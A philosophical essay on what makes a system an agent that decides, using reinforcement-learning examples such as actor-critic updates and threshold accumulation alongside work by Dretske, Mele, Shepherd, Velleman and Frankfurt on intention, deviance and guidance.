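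Suppose an agent is two steps from a piece of fruit worth 10, all its estimates start at 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it reaches the fruit, the value of the last step rises to 5. The next time it makes the trip, the error for the earlier step is $0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, so the value of that step rises to 2.25, although that step has never produced a reward itself. Credit for the fruit passes back along the path in this way. The agent ends up with a high value for stepping toward the fruit, but it doesn't need to represent the fruit.

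An actor-critic system divides the work. The actor holds the policy. The critic estimates $V$, the reward to expect from each situation onward, and after each action it computes

$$d = r + g\,V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $g$ is the discount. If $r = 1$, $g = 0.9$, $V(\text{next}) = 3$ and $V(\text{now}) = 2$, then $d = 1 + 2.7 - 2 = 1.7$. The action turned out 1.7 better than the critic expected, so the critic raises its estimate for the situation the agent was in, and the actor becomes more likely to take the same action there.

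To see how $d$ changes the policy, suppose the actor gives "left" and "right" a score of 0 each, so it chooses each half the time, and it has just gone right. In a common version of the update, the score for the action taken rises by $b \times d \times (1 - p)$, where $b$ is the step size and $p$ was that action's probability. With $b = 0.5$, the score for "right" rises by $0.5 \times 1.7 \times 0.5 = 0.425$, and the score for "left" falls by the same amount. The probability of going right becomes $1/(1 + e^{-0.85})$, or about 70%. If $V(\text{next})$ had been 0, $d$ would have been −1, and the actor would have become less likely to go right even though going right earned a reward.

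After training, an engineer can delete the critic without changing the actor's behaviour, because the actor chooses by its own scores and no longer uses the critic's estimates.

| Design | What it computes when it acts | If the fruit turns bad |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The value of the outcomes it predicts | Changes its choice once its reward table is correct |
| Learned action values | Which action has the highest stored value | Keeps choosing the fruit until further learning lowers the value |
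| Trained actor, critic deleted | A probability for each action | Keeps choosing the fruit |

The actor gives "right" a higher score than "left", and one could call that an evaluation. But the scores don't estimate how much reward the agent will get, and adding 50 to both wouldn't change how the actor behaves. A learned action value does estimate this reward, so it can be too high or too low. The actor is more like the person who has been conditioned to turn left at a junction.

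Butlin separates the designs somewhat differently, because he wants to know which states might resemble experiences that feel good or bad. He thinks DQN's action values are more like feelings of motivation, because they result from evaluating the actions and aren't used in any further reasoning. The Go program AlphaGo has a network that evaluates positions that might arise later in the game, and these evaluations are a better candidate for states that resemble pleasant or unpleasant experiences. They make the program more or less likely to choose moves predicted to lead to those positions, and they do this during play, without further learning.

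### Causes that trigger and causes that structure

If the critic shaped the actor's policy and an engineer then deleted the critic, we can still ask whether the actor steps right because of an evaluation. Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps here. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains it with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68°F. The triggering cause is the drop in temperature. The structuring cause is whatever made such a drop turn on the heater and not the washing machine, in this case something a person did to the wiring long ago. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

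When the trained actor reaches the ledge, its position triggers a step to the right. The critic's estimates during training are part of the structuring cause, because they explain why this position now leads to that step. Dretske held that when we explain behaviour by someone's reasons, we are always looking for a structuring cause. If so, the actor steps to the right because of past evaluations, even without its critic.

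Dretske also asked what it takes for a state to have its effects because of its meaning. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words she sings doesn't help to shatter it. An evaluation could likewise cause an action without its meaning contributing. If the circuit that stores the +10 overheated and the heat warped the motor so that the legs went right, the state that evaluates the fruit as good would have caused the step, but not because it evaluates the fruit as good.

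Dretske's solution depends on learning, which Butlin illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when there is a red pellet in front of the bird. When the bird pecks in that state, it gets food, so learning connects the state to pecking. The connection forms partly because the state coincides with red pellets, so Dretske argues that what the state indicates helps explain what the bird does. The content of the critic's estimates helps explain the actor's behavior in a similar way. The estimates changed the policy according to how much reward they predicted, and opposite estimates would have trained a different actor.

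Ludwig raises three objections to Dretske's account of reasons. The first appeals to intuition. Even if you were convinced that someone had come into existence five minutes ago, with no history of learning, you would still explain what they did by what they believed and wanted. Second, a belief has no fixed effect for learning to establish. If I believe you have insulted me, I may return the insult, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Third, on Dretske's account, a state comes to represent red pellets only when learning has recruited it to cause pecking. By then the state already causes pecking, so the fact that it represents red pellets can't explain why it does.

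The third objection is the most damaging to Dretske's own aim, which was to show that meaning is causally relevant. It is less damaging to the claim about the actor and its critic, because the critic's estimates existed before the policy they produced, and they counted as estimates of reward regardless of what the actor would later do.

According to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003), many critics also complained that Dretske explained why a type of state causes a type of movement, but not how meaning matters to each single movement. The article argues that his framework can be extended to explain this too. The complaint seems fair for deciding, because a decision settles what to do on a particular occasion. A woman who once compared two routes to work, and now takes the better one without thinking, doesn't decide again at each corner. Today's turn may well be an intentional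 action, but her earlier decision explains it.

The actor lacks even that earlier decision. In the example above, the critic graded each step only after the agent had taken it, and never compared stepping right with stepping left beforehand. Thousands of these grades gradually produced a policy. The stored table does result from a decision, made by the engineer who weighed the fruit against the cliff before writing it. The actor's policy results from many evaluations, all made by the system itself, but perhaps the system never decided to go right at the cliff. The past evaluations explain the actor's behaviour, but they don't make each step a decision.

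### Butlin on reinforcement learning and agency

Butlin would still count the trained actor as an agent. On his "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if learning helped shape how it responds to different inputs, and the process that shaped those responses is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions.

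The view is meant to separate DQN from AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet learned by comparing its answer for each image with the correct label. Its answer for one image had no effect on which image came next, and its training would have ignored such an effect anyway. DQN has to learn that a move that earns nothing now may lead to a position where it can score later. Butlin also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word, since their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs.

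Butlin's view almost reverses the results of the causal criterion. He doesn't count a planner as an agent if its programmer supplied its model, even if it compares the value of every outcome before it moves, because it hasn't learned anything. The original agent on the ledge may therefore not count as an agent. The trained actor without its critic does count, because Butlin defines an action by the process that produced it. Systems gradually become agents as learning explains more of what they do, and they remain agents when engineers freeze them after training.

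One objection is that agency should depend on what happens just before the action, such as reasoning, and not on a long history. Butlin replies that such an account has trouble telling DQN from AlexNet, since neither reasons much before it responds. This reply has some force, because both systems compute a set of numbers and pick the highest. But DQN's numbers are estimates of how much reward each action will bring, while AlexNet's are estimates of which label fits a picture, so a defender of present causes could say that only DQN evaluates its options. Butlin might answer that the numbers are estimates of different things only because the two systems were trained differently.

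Butlin also considers a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. This "swampman" would not be an agent at first because it has no history, and Butlin accepts this verdict as correct. Many people will find the verdict hard to accept if the swampman wakes up, weighs whether to walk north or south, and walks north. It also conflicts with Ludwig's intuition about the five-minute-old person.

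The same issue arises for machines that engineers can build. An engineer can record what a trained reinforcement learning system does in each situation, then use supervised learning to train a second system to mimic it. Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent, because instrumental value affected its behaviour only through the data it copied. But suppose the mimic ended up with exactly the same internal connections as the trained actor. Both would respond to every input in the same way and through the same internal process, so a functionalist who looks only at how a system now works would have to treat them alike. To call only the actor an agent, the functionalist must count how a state came about as part of its role. That would also support the claim that past evaluations can make something an agent, but it would give up the idea that the right functional organization is enough for agency.

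## The step from evaluation to decision

An agent on a ledge could work out that the fruit on its right is worth +10 and the fall on its left −100, and still not move. McCarthy's rule for Choose doesn't allow for this, because it returns the preferred action as soon as the comparison is complete. People often evaluate their options without deciding. A woman can conclude that she would be better off in another job and still not have decided to apply for one. Something has to turn her ranking into a commitment, and philosophers disagree about whether she does this or it happens to her.

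### Forming an intention

Mele (2018) holds in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* that deciding to do something is a momentary action of forming an intention to do it. The reasoning beforehand may take weeks, but it isn't part of the deciding. Mele also thinks that we decide only when we are uncertain about what to do. For example, he unlocked his office door one morning without deciding to, because he wasn't at all uncertain. He did intend to unlock it, but he acquired this intention passively, which only means that no act of his formed it.

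Mele's usage is stricter than ordinary usage. *Free Will Lexicon*, by Haggard, Mele and colleagues, allows that hungry people who can have either their favourite meal or a banana may be said to choose the meal, though they were never in any doubt. The agent on the ledge also has nothing to be uncertain about when it compares getting fruit with falling, so on Mele's usage it may go straight from the comparison to an intention without deciding. The functionalist view of deciding fits ordinary usage better, since it requires a comparison but not doubt.

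Other philosophers deny that this last step is an action. Galen Strawson thinks that reasoning usually leads to a decision by a kind of rational reflex, and Wayne Wu suggests that deciding is just the automatic end of deliberation. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) describes deciding as settling the question of whether to do something, which leaves you with an intention to do it. She imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You may be certain that you will go, but you haven't decided to. To make you walk intentionally, they would have to get you to settle the question of whether to walk, which you would do by considering reasons for walking rather than evidence about the chip. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hieronymi thinks that our control over our answers to such questions differs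 in kind from our control over our limbs.

The fact that reasons cause someone to form an intention does not show that forming it is an action. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mental Actions* reports John Gibbons's point that a reason can also cause someone to want something, without any fluke, and coming to want it is clearly not an action.

### Shepherd on control

Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, defends the view that deciding is an action, but he starts with a problem for it. Late in a 1987 NBA Finals game, Magic Johnson had an open shot from slightly too far out. He decided not to take it, and moments later he took a hook shot from much closer. During the hook shot, his intention specified what he was trying to do, so he could fit his movements to it. While deciding about the first shot, he intended only to decide what to do. That intention didn't specify which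 decision to make, so it is hard to see how it could have guided him to one.

A further desire to do whatever is best wouldn't help, because it doesn't specify what is best. An agent also can't simply look up its preferences and act on them, because deliberation can change them. For example, someone who pictures an option vividly may discover that it disgusts them.

Shepherd's solution is to compare deciding to improvised dancing. In an example he borrows from Randolph Clarke, Sue swivels her hips while dancing to the Grateful Dead. She didn't plan the swivel, but she does it intentionally, because her intention to dance draws on movements she has mastered and adjusts them to the music and the other dancers. Shepherd thinks people who deliberate also have a stock of practised operations, such as imagining and comparing, and that forming an intention is another of these. The intention to decide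 what to do keeps the process going, and attention supplies the details that this intention leaves open. A person attends to a plan, recognizes an indication that adopting it is appropriate, and forms an intention with that plan as its content.

This explains how a decision can have a definite content that no earlier intention had, but it is less clear that it makes the final step an action. Shepherd argues that Strawson, who accepts that much of deliberation consists of actions, needs a special reason to deny that it ends in one. But many actions end in something that isn't a further action, as throwing a dart ends in the dart's landing. Strawson could likewise say that we direct our thinking but that forming the resulting intention isn't a further action. Perhaps the best reason to side with Shepherd is that we seem able to stop deliberating at will, for instance when we realize that a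 shop is about to close and we still haven't picked a coat.

The causal criterion doesn't depend on whether the agent actively forms an intention or passively acquires it, because evaluations can cause the intention either way.

### Deciding to decide

Lecture notes on choice from MIT OpenCourseWare say that not every act involves a choice. We can choose to make a choice, as when someone resolves to settle their holiday plans tonight, but normally we just make it. This is a reply to the objection that if deciding is an action, we must first decide to decide, and before that decide to do so, and so on, so that nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar objection against acts of will to Gilbert Ryle.

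Mele thinks that a decision usually arises from an intention to settle what to do. But a driver who comes to an unfamiliar fork can acquire this intention without deciding to have it. The driver can also decide on the left-hand road without intending to decide on that road in particular. In *Deciding*, Mele (2021) argues that ordinary decisions are counterexamples to the thesis that we do something intentionally only if we intend to do that very thing.

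Hugh McCann stops the regress differently, by treating the intention as part of the act. In his view, anyone who makes a decision intends, in making it, to make that very decision. Shepherd objects that this makes the agent's control mysterious, because no earlier attitude helps to explain the decision.

Choosing a method for making decisions also leads to a regress. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that before making a decision we can ask whether we have thought of enough options and which rule to use to choose between them. These questions are decision problems too, so we can ask how to solve them as well. In daily life people stop at some point, and Lin asks what makes it rational to stop there.

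### Accumulation to a threshold

One simple mechanism for stopping is a threshold. Suppose the agent on the ledge now has fruit on both sides, worth 10 on the right and 9.5 on the left. It keeps a running tally that starts at 0. On average the tally drifts upward at a rate $m$, which depends on the difference in value, but noise of size $s$ also pushes it up and down at random. (The noise might come from irregular firing in neurons, or from attention jumping between features of the fruit.) If the tally reaches $+B$ first the agent goes right, and if it reaches $-B$ first the agent goes left. The chance that it goes right, to the better fruit, is

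$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2mB/s^2}}$$

To derive this, let $X$ be the tally and $k = 2mB/s^2$. In a process of this kind, the average of $e^{-2mX/s^2}$ over many runs stays at its starting value of 1. Every run ends at $+B$ or $-B$, so

$$p\,e^{-k} + (1-p)\,e^{k} = 1$$

and solving for $p$ gives the formula. The average time to reach a threshold is $(B/m)\tanh(mB/s^2)$, which approaches $B^2/s^2$ as $m$ approaches 0. With $s = 1$, this gives:

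| Drift $m$ | Threshold $B$ | Chance of the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% either way (the options are equal) | 1.00 |

Doubling the threshold makes the agent more accurate but more than triples the time it takes. Doubling the drift makes it both faster and more accurate. If $m$ equals the difference in value, it is 110 for the original choice between fruit and a cliff, and the agent has a negligible chance of stepping off, about $e^{-220}$.

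The threshold stops the process, but it only partly answers Lin's question. A sensible threshold would depend on how bad a mistake would be compared with a delay, and no part of the model calculates this.

For a functionalist, whether crossing the threshold is a decision or only the mechanism behind one should depend on what the crossing changes. Crossing a threshold isn't sufficient for a decision, since a thermostat also switches on at one. But suppose that once the tally reaches $+B$, the agent stops comparing, resists reopening the question, and guides its next few steps toward the fruit on the right. It is then in a state that plays the role of an intention, and the crossing is the event in which it came to have that intention. I see no further event that a functionalist needs to find. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* uses separate terms for the commitment to an intention and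 for the computational description of how someone reaches it. Both can still apply to the same event, just as turning on the light and alerting the burglar can be one event.

On its own, though, the model fits Strawson's account at least as well as Mele's, since the agent doesn't have to do anything for the tally to reach the threshold. The model would need an addition to fit Shepherd's account. If the agent could lower the threshold when it was short of time, it would have some control over when it stopped deliberating.

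The model also complicates the phrase "because of its evaluations." With a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the agent goes left 27% of the time. Its ranking pushed the tally to the right on those occasions, but the noise outweighed it. If these mistakes are decisions, a decision can't require that the agent ranked the chosen option first and took it for that reason. It might be enough that the evaluations determined how likely each option was.

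### Equal options

When both pieces of fruit are worth 10, the agent's evaluations don't favour either side. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, gives the example of driving up to San Francisco on route 101 or route 280. Your values may not settle which to take, so you just have to form an intention and follow through on it. Mele counts this kind of arbitrary picking as deciding. Shepherd suggests that it can involve a very brief deliberation, in which you notice that the options are about equally good and that it doesn't matter which you pick.

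The causal criterion fails here if it requires evaluations to explain why the agent went right instead of left. But we can amend it to require that evaluations explain why the agent took one of its best options instead of a worse one. The agent's values of 10 explain why it went for a piece of fruit instead of stepping off the cliff or staying put, and chance can explain why it went right. We could check this by lowering the value of the fruit on the right to 1 and seeing whether the agent then reliably went left.

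Some theorists use much the same idea to explain how people act when they have no reason to prefer one option. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, participants flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schurger and colleagues successfully tested a model in which participants move when random fluctuations in neural activity cross a threshold. In this model, chance has that role only when evidence and reasons don't constrain the decision, so the model doesn't support the idea that people choose careers this way.

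Career choices raise a different difficulty. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer or a musician may be unable to rank the two but not regard them as equal, because a small rise in lawyers' pay wouldn't settle the matter. A single tally represents this badly, since any rise in pay would change the drift. Richard Holton argues in *The Act of Choice* that a person's prior beliefs and desires don't determine what they choose, and that once the question of what to do has come up, it typically takes an act of choice to get them to act. The amended criterion can accommodate this if it lets the agent take any option the agent doesn't rank below another. The person's evaluations would then explain why they chose one of these two careers rather than one they would hate.

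### Weakness of will

Shepherd's character Dave is standing in front of the milk in a shop. He wants whole milk with his cereal, but he also wants to lose weight, and he has promised his wife to stop buying whole milk. Suppose he remembers all this, judges that he should buy skimmed milk, and then knowingly buys whole milk. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. Dave's judgment didn't cause his action. If that judgment is his evaluation, he fails the causal criterion, even though he seems to have decided.

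Some philosophers, such as R. M. Hare, deny that anyone can intentionally act against such a judgment. On Hare's view, Dave must have changed his mind or never really made the judgment. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) describes R. Jay Wallace's opposing view that people can step back from their disposition to do what they ought, treat it as one more desire, and choose against it. Wallace thinks rational agents need the power to determine their own actions, and that this risk comes with it.

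Such cases may be rarer than they appear. Holton thinks weakness of will is a failure to stick to a resolution. According to a review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that people who give in to temptation have often changed their judgment by the time they act. At the shelf, Dave may really think that one more bottle won't matter. In that case, his evaluation causes his purchase, and he is weak because he dropped his resolution. But Holton thinks addicts often act against a judgment they still hold, so the problem remains in their case.

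A functionalist can reply that a judgment about what is best is only one kind of evaluation. Dave's desire for whole milk also represents an option as better, and it caused him to buy it. But the definition becomes circular again if whatever causes the action counts as the evaluation, so the desire must also have features of an evaluation that don't depend on its having caused the purchase. It qualifies if it weakens after Dave drinks a large glass of milk and if he weighs it against other things he wants. A muscle spasm that knocked the bottle into his basket would not qualify, because it has neither feature.

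This amendment allows for weak-willed decisions, but the criterion no longer guarantees that a decision reflects what the person thinks best overall. It also doesn't settle whose evaluation it was, which matters when a person's hand moves against their wishes.

### Skilled action

Sue doesn't compare her hip swivel with another move before she does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, often influenced by Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, argue that much of human life is like this. They say a driver or a jazz musician responds directly to what the situation demands. If we explained each movement by mental representations, they argue, we would have to credit these people with implausibly many very specific thoughts.

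Defenders of the standard theory reply that the relevant thoughts needn't be conscious, that practised routines can handle the details, and that long-term goals usually guide the whole activity. Sue's swivel is part of a dance she intended, and perhaps she chose to dance instead of going home. In that case, her evaluations explain why she is dancing, but not why she makes that particular movement.

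The causal criterion therefore gives the wrong result only if we apply it to every action. If it is a condition for deciding, it implies that Sue didn't decide to swivel her hips, which seems right. A condition for being an agent should require only that a being's evaluations cause some of what it does. This would still exclude a creature that had many skills but never compared anything. Someone who thinks such a creature is an agent has to reject the criterion, or at least restrict it to the kind of agency that involves choice.

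A quick decision can still involve a comparison. Johnson had only a moment to decide whether to shoot, but he could compare a long shot now with a closer one later.

### Decisions that are never carried out

Mele calls a decision about what to do now "proximal" and one about what to do later "distal". A person who decides to leave the next day but breaks a leg overnight and never leaves has still made a distal decision. A criterion that requires an evaluation to cause the action wrongly excludes this decision, because there is no action.

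Calling an unexecuted decision incomplete doesn't save the requirement, because the decision already exists before one acts. *Kriegel on the Phenomenology of Action* discusses the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's claim that deciding feels "impatient", with a slight tension that lasts until one acts. Kriegel is describing the experience of deciding, which he thinks needs an experience of trying to complete it. Even if he is right, one must already have decided in order to feel impatient during the wait.

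The better amendment is to require that evaluations cause an intention, which would normally lead to the action. This also gives a better account of the agent whose legs go right because of a jammed motor. If its values made it settle on stepping right, it decided to step right, although its step didn't result from the decision. Whether an agent made a decision and whether it acted on it are then separate questions. A calculator that labels one move "+10" and another "−100" and never settles on either has made no decision.

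Decisions not to act need the same amendment. When Johnson decided not to shoot, he succeeded by not making a movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about such cases. Carolina Sartorio holds that an intentional omission results from the absence of an intention to act. Clarke replies that the person usually intends not to act, and that this intention plays an important causal role. On Clarke's view, Johnson's evaluation of the long shot could have caused an intention not to take it, and that intention could have kept the ball in his hands.

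### The disappearing agent

With these amendments, a decision is a chain of events in which evaluations cause an intention that tends to cause an action. One might object that no one does anything in this chain, because the thoughts cause one another and the agent is merely the place where this happens.

J. David Velleman gave an influential version of this objection in 1992. He observed that people can disown the attitudes that move them. An angry man may blurt out an insult and feel that his anger produced it, rather than he himself. Since it seems possible to disown any of the attitudes in the standard theory, Velleman concluded that they don't "add up to the agent's being involved". He didn't want to add the agent as an extra cause, so he looked for an attitude that an agent can't disown and that could play the agent's role. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Anyone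 who asks whether to act on their anger is already looking for a reason, so they can't disown this desire in the same way.

Millgram writes that the proposal strikes everyone who encounters it as "wacko". Mele objects that a desire can't literally be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires don't. He also thinks Velleman misdescribes the man who blurts out an insult, because the man did take part in what he did, but in a defective way. In Mele's view, the human agent is simply a human being who acts, and the standard theory was never meant to explain wholehearted or autonomous action.

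Harry Frankfurt's work suggests instead that a desire is truly mine if I endorse it by wanting it to move me. (Frankfurt also held that a movement is an action because the agent controls it, not because of its causes, as *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* explains.) A drug addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If the addict acts on the craving anyway, Frankfurt describes the addict as a passive bystander to it. But the desire not to act on the craving is also just a desire, and we can ask what makes it the addict's own. A third desire that endorses the second would raise the same question. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, tries to avoid this regress by requiring only a disposition to endorse what one does, not an actual endorsement at every level.

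Michael Bratman looks for the agent's authority in long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons, such as a policy of giving no weight to spite when deciding what to say to people. He argues that these policies have the authority to settle where the person stands because they give the person's life coherence over time. Millgram doubts that this is enough. He points out that a person's values rarely determine which policy to adopt, so people often adopt one because they need some policy. For example, members of a university department may follow a hiring rule that the department voted for without thinking that the considerations in it are really their own reasons.

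These proposals are about people who can reflect on their motives. The agent on the ledge has a +10, a −100 and a way of comparing them, and it can't disown any of these. Velleman's argument therefore gives no reason to think this agent is missing from its own decision. The argument does suggest that an agent that can reflect on its motives could meet the causal criterion and still be alienated from what it does.

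Agent-causal theorists hold the more radical view that the agent, as a persisting thing, causes the action, and that this can't be reduced to causation by events inside the agent. Helen Steward defends a version on which the whole animal settles what its body will do. If she is right, the functionalist's causal chain from evaluation to action leaves out the most important cause, even in the ledge example.

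A functionalist could agree that the whole agent settles the matter and add that it does so through its parts working together in the right way, much as a person digests lunch by means of a stomach. The agent-causal theorist thinks the agent's causation involves something more, but it is hard to say what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this view, including one from C. D. Broad about timing. The agent exists before it acts as well as when it acts, so citing the agent as the cause can't explain why it acts at noon and not a minute earlier. A change in the agent could explain this, but then the change looks like an event that causes the action. In the accumulation model, the agent steps when it does because its tally has just reached the threshold.

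## How an evaluation must cause an action

The causal criterion, as stated so far, requires an evaluation to cause an intention or an action but doesn't specify how. In 1973 Davidson described a case that shows why this matters. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could get rid of both by loosening his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement that would satisfy it, but he doesn't let go intentionally.

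Davidson adds that the climber may never have chosen to let go. If so, the amended criterion already gives the right result, because the climber's desire caused a slip but no intention. But if he does form the intention to drop the other man, and this intention unnerves him so much that his hands open, then his decision has caused the fall. The fall is still an accident, because he did not carry out the decision.

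### Deviance before and after the movement

Philosophers distinguish two places where a causal chain can go wrong. Consequential deviance occurs between a movement and its intended result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a nephew who intends to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He drives and steers intentionally, but it is a coincidence that this brings about the death he intended. The climber's case is one of basic deviance, which occurs between the intention and the movement, so the climber doesn't perform any action at all.

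One response to consequential deviance is to require that events follow the agent's plan. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser would say that the man didn't kill his enemy intentionally, because his plan was for the bullet to do it. Ezio Di Nucci objects in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that this adds details to what the man intended, and that we can always construct a new case that gets around them. If he planned to hit his enemy in the chest, the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the enemy onto a knife. The plan would have to exclude this too, and eventually it would contain more than anyone has in mind when they pull a trigger.

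Most people who fire a gun expect the bullet to do the killing, and someone could reply that a rough plan like this is enough. In another of Di Nucci's cases, Ian shoots Jen and the bullet takes exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero caught it halfway and steered it. Di Nucci thinks Ian didn't kill Jen, since he didn't control the bullet. If so, even a perfect match with a detailed plan is not sufficient.

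Consequential deviance is less of a problem for an account of deciding. The nephew decided to drive to the house, and his decision caused him to drive in the normal way, so the deviation came only later, on the road. The climber's case is a bigger problem because it shows that an evaluation can cause an intention, and the intention can cause the matching movement, without the agent acting on either.

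### Immediate causes

We might require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, calls this the "causal immediacy strategy". It rules out the climber's case, because nervousness comes between his intention and the opening of his hands. But taken literally, it rules out all bodily action, because nerve signals and muscle contractions always come between an intention and a movement.

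In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser answers a similar objection to his own theory by distinguishing levels of explanation. Nerve signals make up the process by which an intention moves an arm, but they belong to a lower level than intentions and actions, which are part of everyday psychology. At the everyday level, nothing has to come between the intention and the arm's rising. Nervousness also belongs to this level, so it counts as an intermediary.

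This keeps the requirement from being absurd, but it still doesn't identify what is wrong with the climber's case. Suppose that forming the intention directly sets off a spasm in his hands, before he has time to feel anything. Then there is no intermediary at the level of everyday psychology, but he still hasn't let go intentionally.

### Sensitivity to the intention's content

Schlosser proposes that the intention must cause the movement because of its content, which is what the agent intends to do. He argues that nervousness has no such content, so a movement that results from nervousness isn't a response to what the climber intended.

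*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* objects that the content of the climber's intention does make a difference. He is nervous because he intends to drop a man. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him, and he would have kept his grip.

The objection is right about the general content of the intention, but not about its details. Suppose we vary exactly what the climber intends.

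| The climber's intention | If he is in control | If dangerous intentions unnerve him |
|---|---|---|
| Open both hands at once | Both hands open at once | His hands shake and the rope slips |
| Let the rope out slowly | The rope runs out slowly | His hands shake and the rope slips |
| Let go on the count of three | He lets go at three | His hands shake and the rope slips |
| Keep holding the rope | He holds on | He holds on |

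Any intention to drop the man makes the nervous climber slip in the same way, so his movement depends on whether he has such an intention but not on how he means to carry it out. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* calls this missing relation sensitivity, a movement's specific responsiveness to the content of the mental state that causes it. Requiring sensitivity also excludes the climber with the spasm, since the spasm is the same whichever way he meant to let go.

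Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that it is too strict to require movements to respond to content. When he kicks a ball, his legs make many small movements that aren't responses to the content of his wish to kick it. Schlosser replies that these movements are parts of the kick, not causes of it, and that only the kick as a whole has to respond to the intention. A motor programme controls the parts unconsciously.

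Schlosser also considers a professional footballer who tries to bend a free kick around a wall of defenders. She presumably moves a little differently than she would if she only wanted to kick the ball, and this difference is a response to her intention. The ball may still hit the wall, because her control is limited and no amount of practice would give her a motor programme that succeeds every time. Sensitivity therefore doesn't require success, but it comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much is enough. A novice who tries to bend the ball may move exactly as he would for an ordinary kick. He still kicks the ball intentionally, but he has no control over the bend.

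### Reliability and function

Another possible requirement is that the intention reliably cause the movement. This would exclude the climber's slip if it were a fluke, but it may not be one. As *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* points out, a decent person could be expected to grow nervous at the thought of killing a companion, and nervous people often lose their grip. We can imagine a climber whose hands shake so much that he loses his grip every time he forms such an intention. His intention reliably causes the slip, but he still doesn't let go intentionally.

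Mele and Moser's definition of intentional action requires more than regularity. The agent's route to success must be reliable because she has "suitably reliable control" over whether she succeeds. This excludes the shaking climber, but only by using the idea of control, which a causal theorist wants to explain.

A functionalist might prefer to require that the route have the function of carrying out intentions. The pathway from the brain's motor areas to the hands has this function, and trembling doesn't, however regularly it happens to produce what someone intends. But many philosophers think biological functions come from a history of natural selection or learning. On that view, no pathway in the newly formed swampman has a function, so he couldn't let go of a rope intentionally even though his brain and hands work exactly as ours do. A functionalist could instead define a pathway's function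 by what it now contributes to the whole system. They would then have to say which contribution makes it a pathway for carrying out intentions, and the obvious answer is that it adjusts movements to fit them, which brings us back to sensitivity.

### Frankfurt on guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it while it occurs. He thought it was a mistake to look for what makes it an action in what happened beforehand. He defined a movement as purposive if some mechanism stands ready to compensate for forces that would interfere with its course. The mechanism must be independent of those forces, so a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl isn't behaving purposively just because gravity returns it there.

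Purposive movement isn't always action. Carter gives Frankfurt's example of pupils that dilate when the light fades. This adjustment serves a purpose, but the person doesn't guide it. But guidance doesn't require much intelligence. Frankfurt thought that a spider walking across a table directly controls its movements.

An agent can guide a movement without correcting it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. She is satisfied with its speed and direction, so she does nothing to change them. She is still guiding the car, because she is prepared and able to steer or brake if necessary.

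This explains the climber's case well. Once his hands start to shake, he can't tighten them again, so he isn't guiding the slip. It also gives a plausible result if we change the story. Suppose the climber feels the rope beginning to slip and could easily grip it again, but lets it keep slipping because he wants the man to fall. The slip still began with nerves, but from then on he seems to be letting the man go.

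Di Nucci thinks guidance can replace the causal theory. Mele disagrees, arguing that the driver couldn't be satisfied with the car's course unless she had some desire or intention about it. He sees no reason to deny that this desire or intention is a cause of her coasting. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that she might have an intention to coast, not that she must. She may intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting gets her there.

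I think this reply is mostly enough to defend Mele's view. If the driver intended to go somewhere else, she would turn the wheel. Even if she never forms a separate intention to coast, her intention to get home therefore explains which departures from her course she would correct, and without some such intention no departure would count as going wrong.

### Whether readiness is enough

*Agentially Controlled Action* presents a more serious problem for Frankfurt. Most of the time, your breathing is automatic and isn't an action. Sensors in the brainstem and in certain arteries track the gases in your blood, and a centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of your breathing in response. But if you run for a bus and feel out of breath, you can deliberately breathe more deeply, which also involves the motor cortex. You are therefore always ready to intervene if your ordinary breathing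 stops supplying enough oxygen, just as the driver is ready to brake. If readiness is enough for guidance, every breath is an action, perhaps even when you are asleep.

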